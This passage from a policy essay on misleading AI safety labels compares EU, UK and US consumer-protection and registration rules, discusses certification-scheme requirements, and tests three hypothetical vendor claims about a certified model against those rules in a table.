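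When a violation affects several countries and their authorities act jointly, the maximum fine under national law must be at least 4% of the seller's turnover in those countries. The UK has the same two bans in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to impose fines of up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, without going to court.

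Both lists protect only consumers. An employer that buys a recruitment assistant has to rely on separate rules about misleading advertising to businesses. Those rules have no list of automatic bans, so someone has to show that the advertising was likely to mislead. This is a large gap for AI labels, because companies buy many of the products that carry them.

### Registration presented as approval

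Some US rules prohibit sellers from presenting a routine registration as an endorsement. Section 208 of the Investment Advisers Act prohibits a registered investment adviser from implying that the US government has approved it or assessed its abilities. The adviser may still say that it is registered, as long as this is true and the adviser doesn't misrepresent what registration means.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar rule for medical device makers. Under 21 CFR 807.39, registering a factory does not denote approval of the factory or its products. A company that creates an impression of official approval by mentioning its registration or registration number has misbranded the device, which is an offence under US drug and device law. This goes a little further than the rule for advisers, because a company can break it even with a true number if it presents the number misleadingly.

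Each rule covers only one industry. Nothing equivalent appears to apply across AI registers, which are growing in number. California will soon have a register of AI auditors, and some auditors will be tempted to call themselves "state approved". A vendor could likewise overstate the significance of an entry in the EU's database of AI systems. A legislature that creates a register can prevent much of this with one sentence modelled on section 208, and a private scheme can put the same sentence in its licence: "You may say that your product appears in our register. You may not suggest that registration alone means we have tested or approved it."

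### Should AI labels need a certification scheme?

Directive 2024/825 added another practice to the EU's list of automatic bans. Since 27 September 2026, companies may not display a sustainability label, whether environmental or social, unless it is based on a certification scheme or comes from a public authority. For example, a company can no longer design its own green leaf and put it on its packaging without a certification scheme behind it.

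To qualify, a certification scheme must publish its requirements and be open on fair terms to every trader that can meet them. It must consult experts and other interested parties about the requirements, and have procedures for suspending or withdrawing the label. A third party must check compliance. Its competence, and its independence from both the scheme owner and the trader, must be based on recognised standards.

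The directive may already apply to a few AI labels. It covers marks that promote a product by its social characteristics, which can include equal treatment and ethical commitments. An "ethical AI" badge on a consumer product could arguably qualify, but a badge for resistance to prompt injection almost certainly would not.

A similar rule for all AI labels would remove the worst ones, such as badges that vendors award themselves after filling in a questionnaire. It would also force some serious schemes to change. AIUC-1 would probably fail in its present form, because AIUC accredits its own auditors and the rule would require them to be independent of the scheme owner under recognised standards.

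Trademark owners have so far seen no need for new law. *AI Washing* (2026), from the International Trademark Association (INTA), surveys rules in Australia and New Zealand, Brazil, China, Europe and the US. INTA's working group found existing law generally adequate and identified no gaps. However, the group was studying companies that exaggerate their use of AI. Buyers can detect some of those exaggerations by trying the product, but they can't tell by trying it that nobody checked a product carrying an assurance label.

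The stronger objection is that it is too early for the EU to copy the whole rule. Independent checks need accredited firms with staff who can test AI systems, and such staff are scarce. If the EU copied the rule now, the few firms that already qualify could charge what they liked, and useful new labels would be delayed. A ban would also not affect the recruitment vendor, because its slogan is text rather than a mark, and the certificate behind it came from a proper scheme.

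A rule on AI labels should start with the requirements that cost little. It could first require anyone who issues a label to publish the standard, name whoever did the checking and keep a public register of results. It could then require accredited third-party checks once there are enough accredited bodies to do them. Unlike the 2024 directive, the rule should cover sales to businesses from the beginning.

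### Three claims by the recruitment vendor

Suppose the vendor's assistant does run on Model M 2.1, and the vendor tries three claims. The first is its original slogan, "Independently certified safe". The second is "Built on Model M 2.1, which passed Example Scheme's independent tests". The third is the full plain reference, with statements that the product lacks filter F3 and that Example Scheme does not certify it for recruitment.

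| Tool | "Independently certified safe" | "Built on Model M 2.1, which passed…" | Full plain reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC complaint | Strong, because nobody certified the product | Good, because the claim omits the missing filter and the different use | No basis |
| Competitor's suit under section 43(a) | Strong, because the claim is probably literally false | Possible, but likely to need a survey | Should fail |
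| Scheme owner's rights in its name | Little help, because the slogan does not name the scheme | Possible, if buyers think the scheme approved the product | Weak |
| EU and UK lists, for sales to consumers | Automatic ban on false claims of approval | Probably no automatic ban, but an authority can still find the claim misleading | Lawful |
| EU and UK rules, for sales to employers | Misleading | Arguable | Lawful |

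A case against the first claim should succeed almost anywhere, provided the vendor holds no other certificate. The scheme's difficulty is finding someone with the standing and money to bring it.

A careful marketing department would choose the second claim because every word of it is true. In the EU and the UK, a claim can be misleading even if it is factually correct, and the FTC's rule on implied claims leads to the same result. But whoever challenges the claim has to prove what employers understood, and the vendor will argue that business buyers know the difference between a model and a product. The scheme can improve its chances by testing the claim on likely buyers before the dispute starts. If most of them think that the scheme approved the assistant, it can include the results in its first letter to the vendor, which may well persuade the vendor to add the missing facts.

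The third claim is fair as long as its qualifications are as easy to read as the rest. It would become unfair if the vendor printed them in grey under a large badge, or if the host replaced Model M with a cheaper model. The claim also omits the certificate's expiry date. "Example Scheme certified Model M 2.1" will still be true after the certificate expires on 30 June 2027, but a reader could easily think the certificate is current, so the scheme should ask vendors to add the date.
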